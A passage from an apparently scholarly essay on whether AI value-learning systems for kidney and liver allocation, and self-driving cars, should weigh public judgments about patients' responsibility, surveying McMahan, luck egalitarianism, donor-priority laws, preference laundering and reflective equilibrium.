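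McMahan (2007), in *Justice and Liability in Organ Allocation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the ethics of self-defence. He argues that a person is liable to be harmed if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat. Someone who is liable has no justified complaint if others harm him to stop the threat, as long as the harm is necessary and proportionate. Posing a threat isn't enough to make an attacker liable, because then he could justifiably kill a victim who fought back. He doesn't have to be blameworthy, since most people think you may defend yourself against a man who attacks you only because someone has threatened to torture him to death. But if a villain has drugged the attacker so that his body moves against his will, McMahan thinks he is no more liable to be killed than an innocent bystander.

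McMahan then applies this idea to the waiting list. A reckless driver who is already first in line for a liver hits a pedestrian and destroys her liver. McMahan thinks she should get the next one because the driver created a situation in which one of them must die, so the harm should fall on him. McMahan does not claim that the driver deserves to die. In a later version, the driver injures only himself, and his rival for the liver is a woman who caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion as a child. Each threatens the other's survival, but only the driver is responsible for needing a liver. McMahan thinks this modest responsibility is enough to put her first when only one can live. If surgeons could divide the liver, McMahan would save both and perhaps give her the larger part.

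The step from the first driver to the second is open to doubt. An attacker threatens to violate his victim's rights. But a driver who has injured only himself violates no one's rights by joining a waiting list, unless the other patient already has a better claim to the liver, and that is what McMahan is trying to prove. He admits that the two cases differ in a way that seems morally significant. His remaining argument is that people should bear the consequences of their own voluntary choices, which luck egalitarians already believe and their critics reject.

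Readers who accept that step can also apply it to the Moral Machine. Both groups of pedestrians are in the car's path, but only the jaywalkers are there because they ignored a signal. One could therefore spare the lawful group without thinking that anyone deserves to die for jaywalking.

The fairness argument conflicts with some of the public's other preferences. Neuberger and colleagues' respondents put a prisoner near the bottom of the list, but under McMahan's argument, a murderer who caught hepatitis C as a child would take priority over a pleasant man who ruined his own liver in one uncharacteristic episode of reckless driving. McMahan admits that his own intuition, all things considered, is to save the pleasant man. He also holds that people can be responsible only for what they could foresee. If scientists discovered tomorrow that broccoli causes liver disease, he says, nobody would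 blame patients for the broccoli they had already eaten. Yet most of Chan and colleagues' participants put the patient with the unhealthy history second even when he had no easy way to learn of the danger.

A value learner that followed this argument would have to correct some of the public's weights. It would keep a penalty for avoidable risks that a patient at least vaguely knew about, drop the penalty for a criminal record, and reduce or remove the penalty for drinkers who had little control over their drinking. A single weight for "five drinks a day" lacks the information needed to do this. McMahan accepts that nobody could collect such information for every illness, and concludes that responsibility cannot guide the allocation of scarce treatment in general. He leaves open whether hospitals should consider responsibility for livers alone. If they did, he says, people with alcoholism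 could fairly complain unless hospitals also gave overweight patients lower priority for hearts.

### Ties and thresholds

Some defenders would let responsibility decide only when two patients have equal medical need and waiting time, so nobody would lose a liver to a less urgent patient because of drinking. They add that doctors already take a drinking history to plan treatment, so a tie-breaker need not involve much extra prying. *Should responsibility be used as a tiebreaker* (2023) places the question within a long-standing debate about what patients with alcohol-related liver disease should be held responsible for. Some writers point to the decision to start drinking heavily, which people make before they are addicted. Moss and Siegler pointed instead to the failure to seek treatment once alcoholism had developed, a standard that doesn't blame anyone for becoming ill.

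A tie-breaker's influence depends on how often ties occur. Freedman and colleagues' kidney program used its scores only to break ties, yet the scores strongly affected which patients got a kidney. A finer measure of need, such as the 6-to-40 score usually used for liver patients, would leave fewer ties. Designers who want responsibility to play only a small part should simulate how many allocations it would determine.

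*From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility* describes another way to limit the role of responsibility, which is to count it only when nobody will fall below a threshold of sufficient health as a result. In its example, Lynette has mild back pain after ignoring her doctor's advice to exercise, and George has similar pain from a slipped disc. George may see the physiotherapist first because Lynette will be well enough either way. A program following this rule could use responsibility to order the queue for physiotherapy, but it could not count drinking against someone who will die without a liver transplant, because that patient would fall below any such threshold.

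In the paper, Ben Davies and Julian Savulescu think this overprotects patients who are responsible for their condition, because someone who is not responsible may fall below the threshold instead. They would let responsibility weaken a claim even in life-and-death cases, but only when the two patients' needs are comparable. Solomon, the drinker in their liver example, may still go first if he has a 90% chance of dying without immediate treatment and his rival Sunita has a 5% chance of dying within a month.

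Davies and Savulescu also require that the patient had enough control and took an unreasonable risk. Elaine, who eats badly because she works two demanding jobs, does not have enough control for a hospital to hold her diet against her. A parent who goes short of food so her children can eat has damaged her health for a good reason. The same idea might explain why Sylvester and Haeder's respondents were so sympathetic to the coal miner with black lung disease, since mining is a dangerous but reasonable way to earn a living. In practice, Davies and Savulescu would look for patients who had refused clear and accessible offers of help, preferably more than once. These patients might have to wait longer or accept counselling, but they need not lose all treatment.

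A value learner built on these terms would start with no penalty and add one only after checking each condition. For most patients the penalty would stay at zero, even if a large majority of the public wanted to give drinkers lower priority. Albertsen thinks some compromises concede too much. He rejects a weighted lottery because he thinks it unfair that the patient responsible for their illness would sometimes win over the other. He also sees little use here for an alcohol tax, which some luck egalitarians prefer, because money alone won't supply the missing organs.

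### Whether a penalty would change behaviour

Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether it follows rules that would have good results if people generally knew about them. Chan and colleagues point out that responsibility could matter indirectly under such a theory, because a well-known rule that gives drinkers lower priority for transplants might discourage people from drinking. McMahan makes a similar claim about people who are already addicted, arguing that almost anyone with alcoholism would abstain if one more drink meant an immediate and agonising death. Addiction therefore leaves them some control, and a lower place on the transplant list might give them a reason to use it.

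However, McMahan's imaginary penalty is certain and immediate, and a lower place on the list is neither. Suppose that 5% of heavy drinkers eventually need a liver, and that a new rule cuts their chance of getting one from 60% to 40%:

risk of needing a liver and not getting one, before the rule = 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

risk after the rule = 0.05 × 0.60 = 3%

With these invented figures, the rule adds one percentage point to the drinker's existing risk of dying of liver disease, perhaps twenty years from now. Someone who keeps drinking despite that risk may not notice the increase. Neither McMahan nor Chan and colleagues cite evidence that giving drinkers lower priority would reduce drinking.

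The closest evidence comes from laws that give organ donors priority if they later need a transplant. Albertsen (2023), in *Priority for organ donors in the allocation of organs*, reviews their effects. Israel's parliament passed such a law in 2008, and registrations rose then and again before April 2012. People who signed up by that date qualified for priority at once, while later registrants had to wait three years. The second rise suggests that people were responding to the priority itself, though publicity campaigns and easier registration also helped. Donation also increased after Singapore adopted a priority rule in 1987, but Singapore changed other parts of its law at the same time. In Chile, many people had opted out of donation after the government made everyone a donor by default. A priority rule stopped this trend but did not reverse it.

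Laboratory experiments also suggest that giving donors priority increases donation. *Priority to Organ Donors* (Albertsen, 2017) describes a game by Kessler and Roth in which players earned money for each round they survived and faced a known chance of kidney failure or brain death. Before each round, they decided whether to be donors. More players agreed when donors had priority for kidneys. In later experiments, the increase was smaller when players could get priority without really being willing to donate.

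So people do respond to priority when the response is easy. Signing a donor register takes a few minutes and requires nothing more while the person is alive, whereas giving up alcohol may take years and several failed attempts. A designer cannot assume that a rule which gets people to register as donors would also get them to stop drinking.

If the aim is to change behaviour, the hospital has to publish the rule, because a weight that nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. The rule should also apply only to conduct after publication. The size of the penalty should depend on how many people it prompts to change, regardless of what the public thinks drinkers deserve, and the hospital should drop a penalty that has no effect. Credit for stopping would be easier to defend on these grounds, because a newly diagnosed patient has a strong motive to change and can still do so. The public would probably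 favour it too, since participants in Chan and colleagues' first experiment held patients less responsible for missing a transplant if they stopped after diagnosis.

### Priority for people who give

Donor-priority laws are also a precedent, because they make a patient's place in line depend partly on something other than medical need. Israel's law, the most elaborate, adds points to the clinical scores that surgeons already use. The table gives the points as published in 2010, with each clinical score's range in brackets.

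| Who gets the points | Kidney (0–18) | Liver (6–40) | Lung (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living donors, and close relatives of dead donors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 15 |
| People registered as donors for at least three years | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Close relatives of registered donors | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A patient who qualifies in more than one way receives only the highest award. Very urgent liver, lung and heart patients come first whether or not they have points, and donor status matters among them only when their needs are equal. Children and people with limited cognitive abilities have the same priority as registered donors, but people who refuse to donate for religious reasons have no exemption. Two points cover about 11% of the range for kidneys but only about 6% for livers, a difference that Albertsen considers unfair.

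Singapore treats people as donors unless they object. Under its 1987 law, anyone who hasn't objected "shall have priority over a person who has registered such objection." Since 1996, the United States has given priority only to people who have donated a kidney while alive, not to those who merely register. Nobody has assessed whether this policy increases donation, and a 2016 study found that many eligible donors had waited a long time to receive their priority.

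In a fixed queue, moving one patient up moves another down, so these rules harm other patients even if we call them rewards. Albertsen uses this point to connect the rules with penalties for lifestyle. He argues that someone who refuses to donate and someone who recklessly damages his own liver both worsen the shortage and leave others to bear the consequences. He starts from the luck egalitarian case for holding people responsible for their illnesses and extends it to donation. A supporter of lifestyle penalties could argue in the other direction, that if refusing to donate justifies a penalty, heavy drinking justifies one even more. Only a tiny fraction of people die in circumstances that allow donation, so one refusal usually deprives nobody of an organ, while a drinker who receives a transplant always uses one.

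But legislators can accept the first kind of rule without accepting the second. Almost anyone can join a donor register, including people whose health rules out a living donation. The register also records who joined and when, so hospitals don't need to investigate anyone's past. A registered donor offers other patients the same kind of help that he may later want from them, while staying sober involves no such exchange. Israel's law isn't based purely on responsibility, because it gives points to people whose relatives registered. Albertsen criticises this as rewarding them for someone else's choice.

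The precedent therefore supports a value learner that gives patients some credit for donating or registering, if the public wants this. It doesn't support penalizing a history of drinking as if it were the opposite of a donation. Designers may learn more from how Israel limits the effect of conduct. Points can outweigh only modest differences in clinical score, the most urgent patients are handled separately, and people who could not fairly be expected to register are exempt.

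### The designer's own opinion

A program that leaves out responsibility and considers only need, benefit and waiting time still reflects a moral view about what matters, and most of Chan and colleagues' participants acted on a different one. *Discrimination Based on Personal Responsibility* notes that some health care practitioners also accept personal responsibility as a reason for setting priorities, though perhaps in a broader sense. Developers have no special training that would make their own moral views a better default.

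Chan and colleagues say that act consequentialists, who reject the popular view, still have to show why it is mistaken and how so many people came to be confused. Developers who overrule the public could reasonably face the same demand. At a minimum, they should state publicly what they removed and why, so that the hospital or its patients can object. The language models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* left responsibility out without any such statement.

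This kind of humility doesn't require developers to keep every preference they find. Developers who removed the preference for executives found in the Moral Machine results, for example, would be following the view visitors stated on the sliders. Developers also influence the results before they delete anything, by choosing the attributes and wording the questions, so they cannot avoid responsibility for the outcome by pointing to the survey.

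Humility is also a reason to give weight to the minority of Chan and colleagues' participants who preferred a random draw. If the program always followed the majority, the minority's preference would have no effect, and the patient with the unhealthy history would have no chance of getting the kidney. The program could instead pick one participant's answer at random and carry it out, tossing a coin if that person had wanted a random draw. When both patients could easily have learned of the risk, the patient with the unhealthy history would then get the kidney 16% of the time: 2% from participants who chose him outright and 14% from the coin tosses. When they had no easy way to learn of it, his chance would be 19.5%. The majority's preferred patient would still get the kidney most of the time, but the allocation would also reflect the public's disagreement.

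## The case for excluding them

Some critics think a hospital should ignore patients' past conduct, however carefully the designers of its allocation algorithm have collected and combined the public's answers. Several of their arguments concern patients and doctors: that a lower place on the list amounts to punishment, that nobody can be sure enough who is responsible, that the penalty is too harsh, and that enforcing it would corrupt medical care. Other arguments concern the public's answers, and support discarding certain preferences before adding up the rest.

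### Whether losing a kidney is a punishment

Kennett (2024), in *Undeserving Patients*, argues that refusing someone treatment because of past behaviour is effectively retributive punishment. She understands punishment as harsh treatment that people impose on someone they blame and that expresses their disapproval. A patient who loses his place in the queue because he drank is treated harshly, has no say in it, and will probably take it as a judgment on him. If so, the hospital owes him what a court owes a defendant: proof beyond reasonable doubt, an advocate, and a penalty in proportion to the offence. Kennett doubts that medical staff are equipped to make such decisions or should have to.

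Kennett supports this with evidence of how patients with stigmatised conditions are already treated. In one study she cites, 60% of 300 people who injected drugs reported ill treatment by hospital staff, and 57% reported it by doctors. Yet nobody denies care to people who hurt themselves in expensive extreme sports, and heart disease from executive stress attracts less disapproval than heart disease from smoking. She concludes that ideas about character, such as gluttony and weakness of will, influence which conditions people want to hold against patients. She doesn't expect an AI program to make the process impartial, because such programs tend to reproduce existing discrimination. We can't tell from the kidney surveys whether she is right about the public, because they cover drinking, smoking and drugs but not skiing.

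Chan and colleagues reply that choosing between patients is different from punishing one of them. A court can acquit a defendant without sending anyone else to prison, whereas a doctor passes over one patient only because another needs the same kidney. She can judge him responsible for his illness without condemning him. Chan and colleagues also distinguish inflicting harm from failing to help. For these reasons, they think hospitals can do without trials. Under a general policy, hospitals could presume that patients are responsible and let them argue for exceptions, though sick people would then have to prove their own excuses.

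The survey by Chan and colleagues gives this reply some support. Participants leaned towards agreeing that losing the kidney would be the patient's "own fault", but fault is a weak measure of condemnation. A traveller can admit that missing a train was her own fault without thinking she deserves to suffer for it. Chan and colleagues chose the word because they worried that people might not understand what it meant to be responsible for not receiving a kidney. They did not ask whether participants felt angry with the patient or wanted him to be worse off.

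The participants' allocations also look more like triage than punishment. Criminal courts usually punish recklessness more severely than negligence, but participants gave the kidney to the rival about as often when the patient had known the risk as when the patient could easily have learned it. The comparison is rough because courts can vary the severity of a sentence, while participants could only give or withhold a single kidney. Offering a spare kidney as well would be a better test, but Chan and colleagues did not do this.

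Kennett's argument is stronger against the low priority that Neuberger and colleagues' respondents gave a prisoner, whose crime had nothing to do with his liver. It is also stronger as a point about how patients will understand a rule, because someone who reads that he was ranked second for his past drinking may feel condemned, whatever the designers intended.

### How sure a hospital would have to be

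Shaw (2024), in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*, starts from the sceptical view that nobody is morally responsible in the sense that would make them deserve blame or hardship. Sceptics argue that choices determined by our biology and surroundings are ultimately beyond our control, and that any undetermined choices are merely random. Shaw argues that the more severely we harm someone, the more certain we must be that the harm is justified. Philosophers who have studied the question for years still disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible, so she thinks nobody can be certain enough to impose a serious penalty on a sick person, whether or not the sceptics are right.

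There is further doubt about individual patients. Addiction may have begun in childhood, and heavy drinking often accompanies mental illness, stress or poor education. Responsibility is also only the first of three things that a defender of a desert-based penalty has to establish. The behaviour must have been morally wrong as well, and the penalty must be in proportion to it. Suppose someone is 80% confident of each claim, and that the doubts are independent:

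confidence in all three = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51

These figures are invented, but they show how moderate doubts about each step can add up to a serious doubt about the penalty.

The claim of wrongdoing looks especially doubtful for drinkers and smokers, who mostly harm themselves. Shaw compares two imaginary men. Carl is a conscientious doctor who cooks healthy meals for his children and volunteers in his community, but he neglects his own health, perhaps because of the strain. Damien does no more for others than the law requires and makes money from unhealthy products, but he takes perfect care of his own health. A program that recorded only how each man treated his own health would rank Carl below Damien.

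Some defenders of lower priority would answer that they never accused Carl of wrongdoing. McMahan, for instance, holds that someone can be liable to lose out without being blameworthy. Shaw thinks that if someone isn't culpable, it is hard to show that he should bear a loss because he brought it on himself. Her example is a driver who once fails to fasten his seatbelt, skids on ice and suffers severe brain injuries. He contributed to his injuries, but few people would leave him to die.

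The harder problem for Shaw is that a demand for near certainty works best when we can avoid harming anyone. A court that doubts a defendant's guilt can let him go, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients has no similar option. Even a coin toss leaves the patient who never drank with an even chance of going without. Civil courts, which also have to choose between two parties, usually ask only whose case is more likely to be true. By that standard, even a moderate probability that one patient is responsible could count in favour of the other.

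Shaw answers this objection by arguing that responsibility is a particularly bad tie-breaker because, unlike expected benefit, it carries stigma. The stigma would hurt patients and their families when they are most vulnerable, and fear of blame could make even patients whom nobody blames mistrustful. These are good reasons for caution, but they concern the policy's effects, so her case no longer rests on uncertainty alone. A defender of the tie-breaker could accept all her doubts about free will and still ask whether the stigma is bad enough to justify ignoring the other patient's possibly stronger claim.

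### Abandoning people for ordinary mistakes

The harshness objection is that luck egalitarians offer too little help to people whose own choices have ruined them. Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, describes an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. The ambulance crew learn that he was at fault and leave him to die by the road. Even if they rescue him first and a judge establishes his fault later, a strict luck egalitarian would say he has no claim of justice to stay on his respirator. Anderson thinks a society that treats him this way fails to show him equal respect and concern.

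She also points out that a strict version would deny publicly funded care to firefighters and miners hurt at work, because they chose dangerous jobs. Defenders can exempt risks that benefit other people, but someone then has to decide which risks are worthwhile. Many liberals think the state should not rank its citizens' ways of life, and a hospital program with a list of excusable and inexcusable risks would openly rank them.

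Luck egalitarians have several replies. Voigt (2007), in *The Harshness Objection*, argues that critics overstate the problem. Unequal luck also affects people's choices, so in real cases a luck egalitarian will nearly always owe the imprudent person at least partial compensation. Voigt adds that partial compensation may not prevent a catastrophe. This is a serious limitation in transplantation, because a kidney cannot be divided, and the closest equivalent would be a reduced chance in a lottery. She also objects on theoretical grounds that a consistent luck egalitarian would have to call it unjust to help someone who lost a pure gamble, even if helping burdened no one.

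In *Rarely harsh always fair*, Stemplowska replies that a sensible luck egalitarian would first decide which options society should protect, so that people who choose them do not bear the full consequences when things go wrong. In *The Harshness Objection is Not (too) Harsh for Luck Egalitarianism*, Inoue (2022) argues that the luck egalitarian idea of equal treatment does not support excessive penalties in health care, because they would be disrespectful. Both replies make the theory less harsh, but they also move it further from a survey weight that penalizes every heavy drinker for past drinking.

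Albertsen and Nielsen (2020), in *What Is the Point of the Harshness Objection?*, distinguish four versions of the harshness objection to luck egalitarianism. Critics may mean that the theory offends common intuitions, that it permits terrible outcomes, that the outcomes are out of proportion to the mistake, or that it contradicts its own commitment to treating people as equals. They think only the last is a lasting problem for luck egalitarians. They describe a simple reply to the appeal to intuition, which is to add a second victim. Leaving a reckless driver untreated seems cruel when the ambulance crew could easily save him. But if the crew can save only one person, it seems worse to save him than the innocent pedestrian he hit.

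That reply matters here because in both kidney allocation and the Moral Machine, saving one person means not saving another. Anderson's driver needed care that the crew could have given without abandoning anyone else. Her argument therefore shows that hospitals should not refuse drinkers a transplant when there is an organ to spare, but not that they should choose at random between drinkers and other patients when organs are scarce.

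The complaint about proportion is still useful for setting a limit. Albertsen and Nielsen suspect that anyone who makes it already accepts that responsibility should count to some degree. Shaw disagrees, arguing that someone who rejects retributivism can still call death a disproportionate punishment for shoplifting by the retributivist's own standard. She adds that a scale of penalties can have a maximum, so that no degree of imprudence justifies an extreme result. For a self-driving car, such a limit might rule out killing three jaywalkers to save one lawful pedestrian. It would give less guidance when the car must kill either one jaywalker or one lawful pedestrian.

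### What happens in the consulting room

Hansson (2018), in *The Ethics of Making Patients Responsible*, imagines a doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking, lose weight and take a daily walk. The patient returns three months later, having failed at all three, and the doctor tells him his worsening disease is his own fault. Hansson thinks most people would find the remark unprofessional, even though the doctor had given the patient responsibility for these changes.

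He explains the reaction by separating task responsibility, the duty to do something about one's illness, from blame responsibility, being blameworthy for it. Doctors encourage patients to accept the task but don't blame them for failing, and Hansson thinks they are right. Suppose that 90 of 100 smokers are able to quit, and that 60 of those 90 do. The 40 who still smoke include 30 who could have stopped and 10 who could not:

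chance that a patient who failed could have succeeded = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

A doctor can therefore be fairly confident in telling a new patient "you can do it", but less confident in telling one who failed "you could have done it". Blame may also harm patients. Hansson cites evidence that obese patients who face stigma lose less weight, and that patients who blame themselves for their illness have a higher risk of depression.

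If priority depended on blame, he argues, doctors would have to look for faults in their patients' lives and restrict treatment because of them. Patients would gain by lying about how much they smoked or what they ate, and their doctors would be more likely to misdiagnose them. To spare doctors from judging blame, hospitals could have them gather the facts and let a committee or program set the priorities. But patients would still know that what they told their doctors could affect their priority.

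Many transplant programmes require six months of abstinence, which already gives a patient who drank last month a reason to hide it, so excluding desert would not make every patient candid. But a penalty for past conduct would also give a reason to hide past drinking to someone who stopped ten years ago. Her doctor may need to know about that drinking, and it may no longer be of much use in predicting how she will do after a transplant.

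### Equal competition for livers

The dispute over liver transplants for alcoholic patients long predates programs trained on public preferences. In *Should alcoholics compete equally for liver transplantation?*, Moss and Siegler (1991) argued for giving these patients lower priority, partly on grounds of fairness and partly because they doubted that the public would keep supporting transplants under a first-come, first-served system. They considered livers a special case because donor livers were so scarce and one disease accounted for so much of the need.

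In the same issue of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Carl Cohen, Martin Benjamin and colleagues (1991) rejected a ban on liver transplants for alcoholics in *Alcoholics and Liver Transplantation*. They argued that doctors do not inspect other patients' moral records before treating them. If hospitals penalised alcoholics for helping to cause their illness, they would have to penalise everyone equally at fault to be consistent. They also found that the evidence on survival did not justify excluding alcoholics as a group, and recommended assessing them individually, like other candidates.

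Moss and Siegler had asked for lower priority, not a ban, but the demand for consistency applies to both. Hospitals could meet it and still consider responsibility by investigating everybody, but that would be so intrusive and difficult that letting alcoholics compete equally is the more practical way to be consistent. Even McMahan concedes that singling out alcoholics may seem unfair.

Freedman and colleagues' kidney program has the same defect on a small scale, since drinking is the only avoidable risk that can count against a patient. Alcohol-related disease has become one of the leading reasons for liver transplants in the United States and Europe since 1991. A general public revolt therefore seems less likely now than it did then, though many of these patients had to show that they had stopped drinking first.

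### Preferences that nobody has to satisfy

Some utilitarians, who would normally count everyone's preferences, make a different argument for exclusion. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi wanted to leave out antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help her hurt another. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this kind of screening "laundering" in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), and distinguished filters on inputs, which discard preferences before anyone adds them up, from filters on outputs, such as constitutional rights, which block some results afterwards.

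The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) discusses the same problem for machines in *Human Compatible*. In a simple version of his model, what Alice wants depends partly on how well Bob is doing:

Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + c × Bob's well-being

If Alice cares about Bob, c is positive. If she is malicious, c is negative, and she gains when he suffers. Russell thinks designers could reasonably have a machine disregard that gain. But he notes that envy and pride, which are far more common than sadism, also make c negative, because people enjoy being better off than their neighbours. A machine that ignored all such feelings would ignore much of what people want.

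The formula also helps to test whether a desert judgment is antisocial. A respondent who gives the only kidney to an abstainer puts more weight on the abstainer's well-being than on the drinker's, but she may still put considerable weight on the drinker's. Malice would require a negative weight, which a choice over a single kidney cannot reveal. If she would also give the drinker a spare kidney, her judgment doesn't belong on Harsanyi's list.

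A strict retributivist might withhold even the spare kidney. In the formula she looks the same as a malicious person, though she may take no pleasure in the drinker's suffering and sincerely believe that justice requires it. Their responses to excuses can help tell them apart, since someone who simply dislikes drinkers has no reason to care what a particular drinker could have known. Chan and colleagues' participants became somewhat more willing to give the patient a chance when he had no easy way to learn of the danger, which is modest evidence that many of their answers came from moral judgment rather than spite. The respondents who gave fewer organs to intravenous drug users, whether or not drugs had caused the illness, are harder to defend.

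Ronald Dworkin proposed a wider filter in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He objected to counting external preferences, which concern what other people should get, because a person's share would then depend on how much others liked or respected him. Desert judgments are external preferences, so the filter would exclude them. Applied consistently, it would also exclude nearly every other answer in a kidney survey, including a wish to favour younger patients or parents, because most respondents are not waiting for a kidney themselves.

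These filters were meant for theories that add up what would satisfy people. A kidney survey can instead be used to ask people what they think is fair, as one might ask a jury. There is reason to disregard a jury's verdict if the jurors are prejudiced or mistaken. Harsanyi's argument applies to prejudiced judgments, but it gives no reason to discard a sincere judgment of desert. To exclude that, a designer would have to show that it is wrong or inappropriate.

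### Majorities and roles

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine a proposal to estimate each person's moral weights from Moral Machine choices and average them. They assume a population made up of a majority and a minority, each united in its views. Even when everyone answers honestly, the minority gets its way in a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the gap widens as the groups disagree more. If people can misstate their views to gain influence, the majority wins every dispute whenever the system reaches a stable state.

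Averaging people's weights can give a minority less than its proportional share of decisions. Suppose that, in allocating kidneys, 70% of the public cares only about drinking and 30% only about age. The averaged weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The groups disagree when the younger patient is the heavier drinker, and the minority wins only if the difference in age is more than 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as large as the difference in drinking. If both differences follow the same bell curve, independently of each other, the minority wins about 26% of disputes, less than its 30% share of the public.

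This is a good reason to distrust averages, but it applies equally to age, dependants and anything else people disagree about. Feffer and colleagues discuss other ways of combining views, including following one randomly chosen person, which would give each group influence in proportion to its size. Excluding desert judgments entirely would instead give the people who oppose them their way in every case.

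The objection is stronger when the minority are the people the rule will burden. Most respondents are not heavy drinkers, so they can vote for a penalty they never expect to face. Democracies often protect minorities from such votes with rights, which are output filters in Goodin's sense. A hospital could similarly guarantee every medically suitable patient a reasonable chance of a transplant, regardless of the learned weights.

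In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that a system should instead follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects should be able to agree on. We expect a triage nurse to treat a drunk driver according to his injuries, whatever she or the public thinks of him. If an allocation program has a similar role, its designers can leave desert out without proving that the public is wrong about it.

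Those who appeal to the role to justify exclusion still have to establish what the role includes. Israeli hospitals give extra points to registered organ donors, so medical need and benefit are not the only possible standards for a transplant system. People with alcoholism would have to be among those who agree to the standards, and they would be unlikely to accept a rule that always put them last. They might or might not accept a small penalty for refusing repeated offers of treatment. Until someone asks them, the appeal to the role gives designers a reason to start without a penalty, but not to rule one out permanently.

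### What officials have already excluded

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. Rule 9 forbids cars from distinguishing between people in an unavoidable accident by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though it allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. Yet the same rule forbids people involved in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved.

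The commission excluded personal features but kept a kind of causal responsibility. The rule applies most clearly to passengers, whose car may not save them by swerving into a bystander on the pavement. This holds even if the passengers have done nothing wrong, so the rule does not depend on desert. How it applies to jaywalkers is less clear, because it mentions neither traffic signals nor fault. Someone who walks into traffic against a signal arguably helps to create the risk, in which case the car should protect the lawful pedestrian, as most of the Moral Machine's visitors wanted. But one could also say that only the people who make, own and use the car create the risk, and that both pedestrians are uninvolved.

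The ethics committee of the American national transplant network holds that being a prisoner should not by itself prevent someone from being considered for a transplant, and that past behaviour which led to organ failure should not be the sole basis for excluding a candidate. In Britain, the official principle is that prisoners should receive health care equivalent to everyone else's. Shaw cites this principle in arguing that adding a health penalty to a criminal one would punish the same person twice. These positions conflict with how Neuberger and colleagues' British respondents ranked the prisoner.

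The wording about self-inflicted illness is weaker than a ban, because behaviour can still be one of several reasons for rejecting someone, as long as it is not the only one. An American patient's place on the liver waiting list depends mainly on a medical score, which is not based on blame. But transplant teams decide who joins the list, and that decision leaves much more room for personal judgment. Removing drinking from the allocation formula would not help a patient whom the team had already turned away.

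## The case for revising them by reflection and deliberation

A survey respondent who quickly chooses to give a kidney to an abstainer rather than a heavy drinker may be expressing a conviction, but she may also be wrong about the facts or influenced by the order of the questions. Supporters of a middle position therefore want a value learner to learn the judgments people would make if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned consistently and were free of bias. A preference against heavy drinkers would count only to the extent that it survived these corrections. Philosophers have proposed two methods, one that corrects individual judgments and another that tests public opinion against ethical theories. Both assume that reflection changes what people think, but there is little evidence that it changes their judgments about drinkers.

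### Predicting a better-informed answer

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a surgeon woken at 3 a.m. because a kidney donor had died in a car crash. He had a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to review charts, and he presumably liked some of his patients more than others. They propose a program that learns from the surgeon's own judgments in hundreds of cases and predicts what he would say if he were informed, rational and impartial. If the prediction matched his choice, he could be more confident. If it didn't, he would have a reason to reconsider or ask the ethics committee, but he would still make the decision.

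The proposal draws on ideal observer theory, which says roughly that an act is wrong if an informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only a weaker version, in which such disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong.

The first steps resemble those of Freedman and colleagues' kidney study, except that researchers check the list of features with new respondents, offer a coin toss as a third option, and train a program to predict each person's choices.

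The researchers then look for errors. To measure ignorance, they give groups of respondents different amounts of information and compare their answers. To measure confusion, they describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives drinking great weight only when comparing nine features, she may have lost track of the others. To reduce bias, they leave out features that respondents say should not count. If the order or wording of the questions affects the answers, the program predicts what people would say after seeing both versions.

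Suppose that 75% of respondents favour the abstainer when the comparison doesn't mention the patients' prospects, but only 65% of a similar group do so after reading that both patients have the same prospects. The program would attribute the ten-point difference to guesses about survival and discard it. It would keep the remaining support unless another correction removed it.

The idea of correcting for ignorance comes from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that later research confirmed this. But Marshall expected information to have less effect on people who supported the death penalty as retribution. The same may be true of kidney allocation, because someone who thinks that past drinking weakens a patient's claim to a kidney need not be mistaken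 about any fact.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method would probably reduce the penalty for heavy drinking without removing it, though they do not work through that case. Filtering out bias would not change the penalty. In their team's early surveys, the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth as reasons for choosing a recipient, but most thought that alcohol abuse should matter, whether it came before or after diagnosis. Correcting beliefs about survival would remove part of the penalty, though most of Chan and colleagues' participants still ranked the patient with the unhealthy history second when prospects were equal. Considering what a patient knew and could control might reduce it further.

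An informed respondent would also have to consider that drinking may not have caused a patient's kidney disease. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that this is always a matter of probability, which depends on how much the patient drank and when. A program that took this into account would penalise some drinkers heavily and others hardly at all.

### Testing public views against ethical theories

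The second proposal adapts reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls recommended for moral reasoning. In this method, a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts both until they fit together. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, start from the public's judgments instead and aim to produce a policy.

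Savulescu and colleagues begin by screening the survey data, a step they call laundering. Researchers check that the sample is representative, that respondents understood the question and had time to think, and that irrelevant changes of wording do not change the answers. Where possible, they also compare what people say with what they do. In their example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so.

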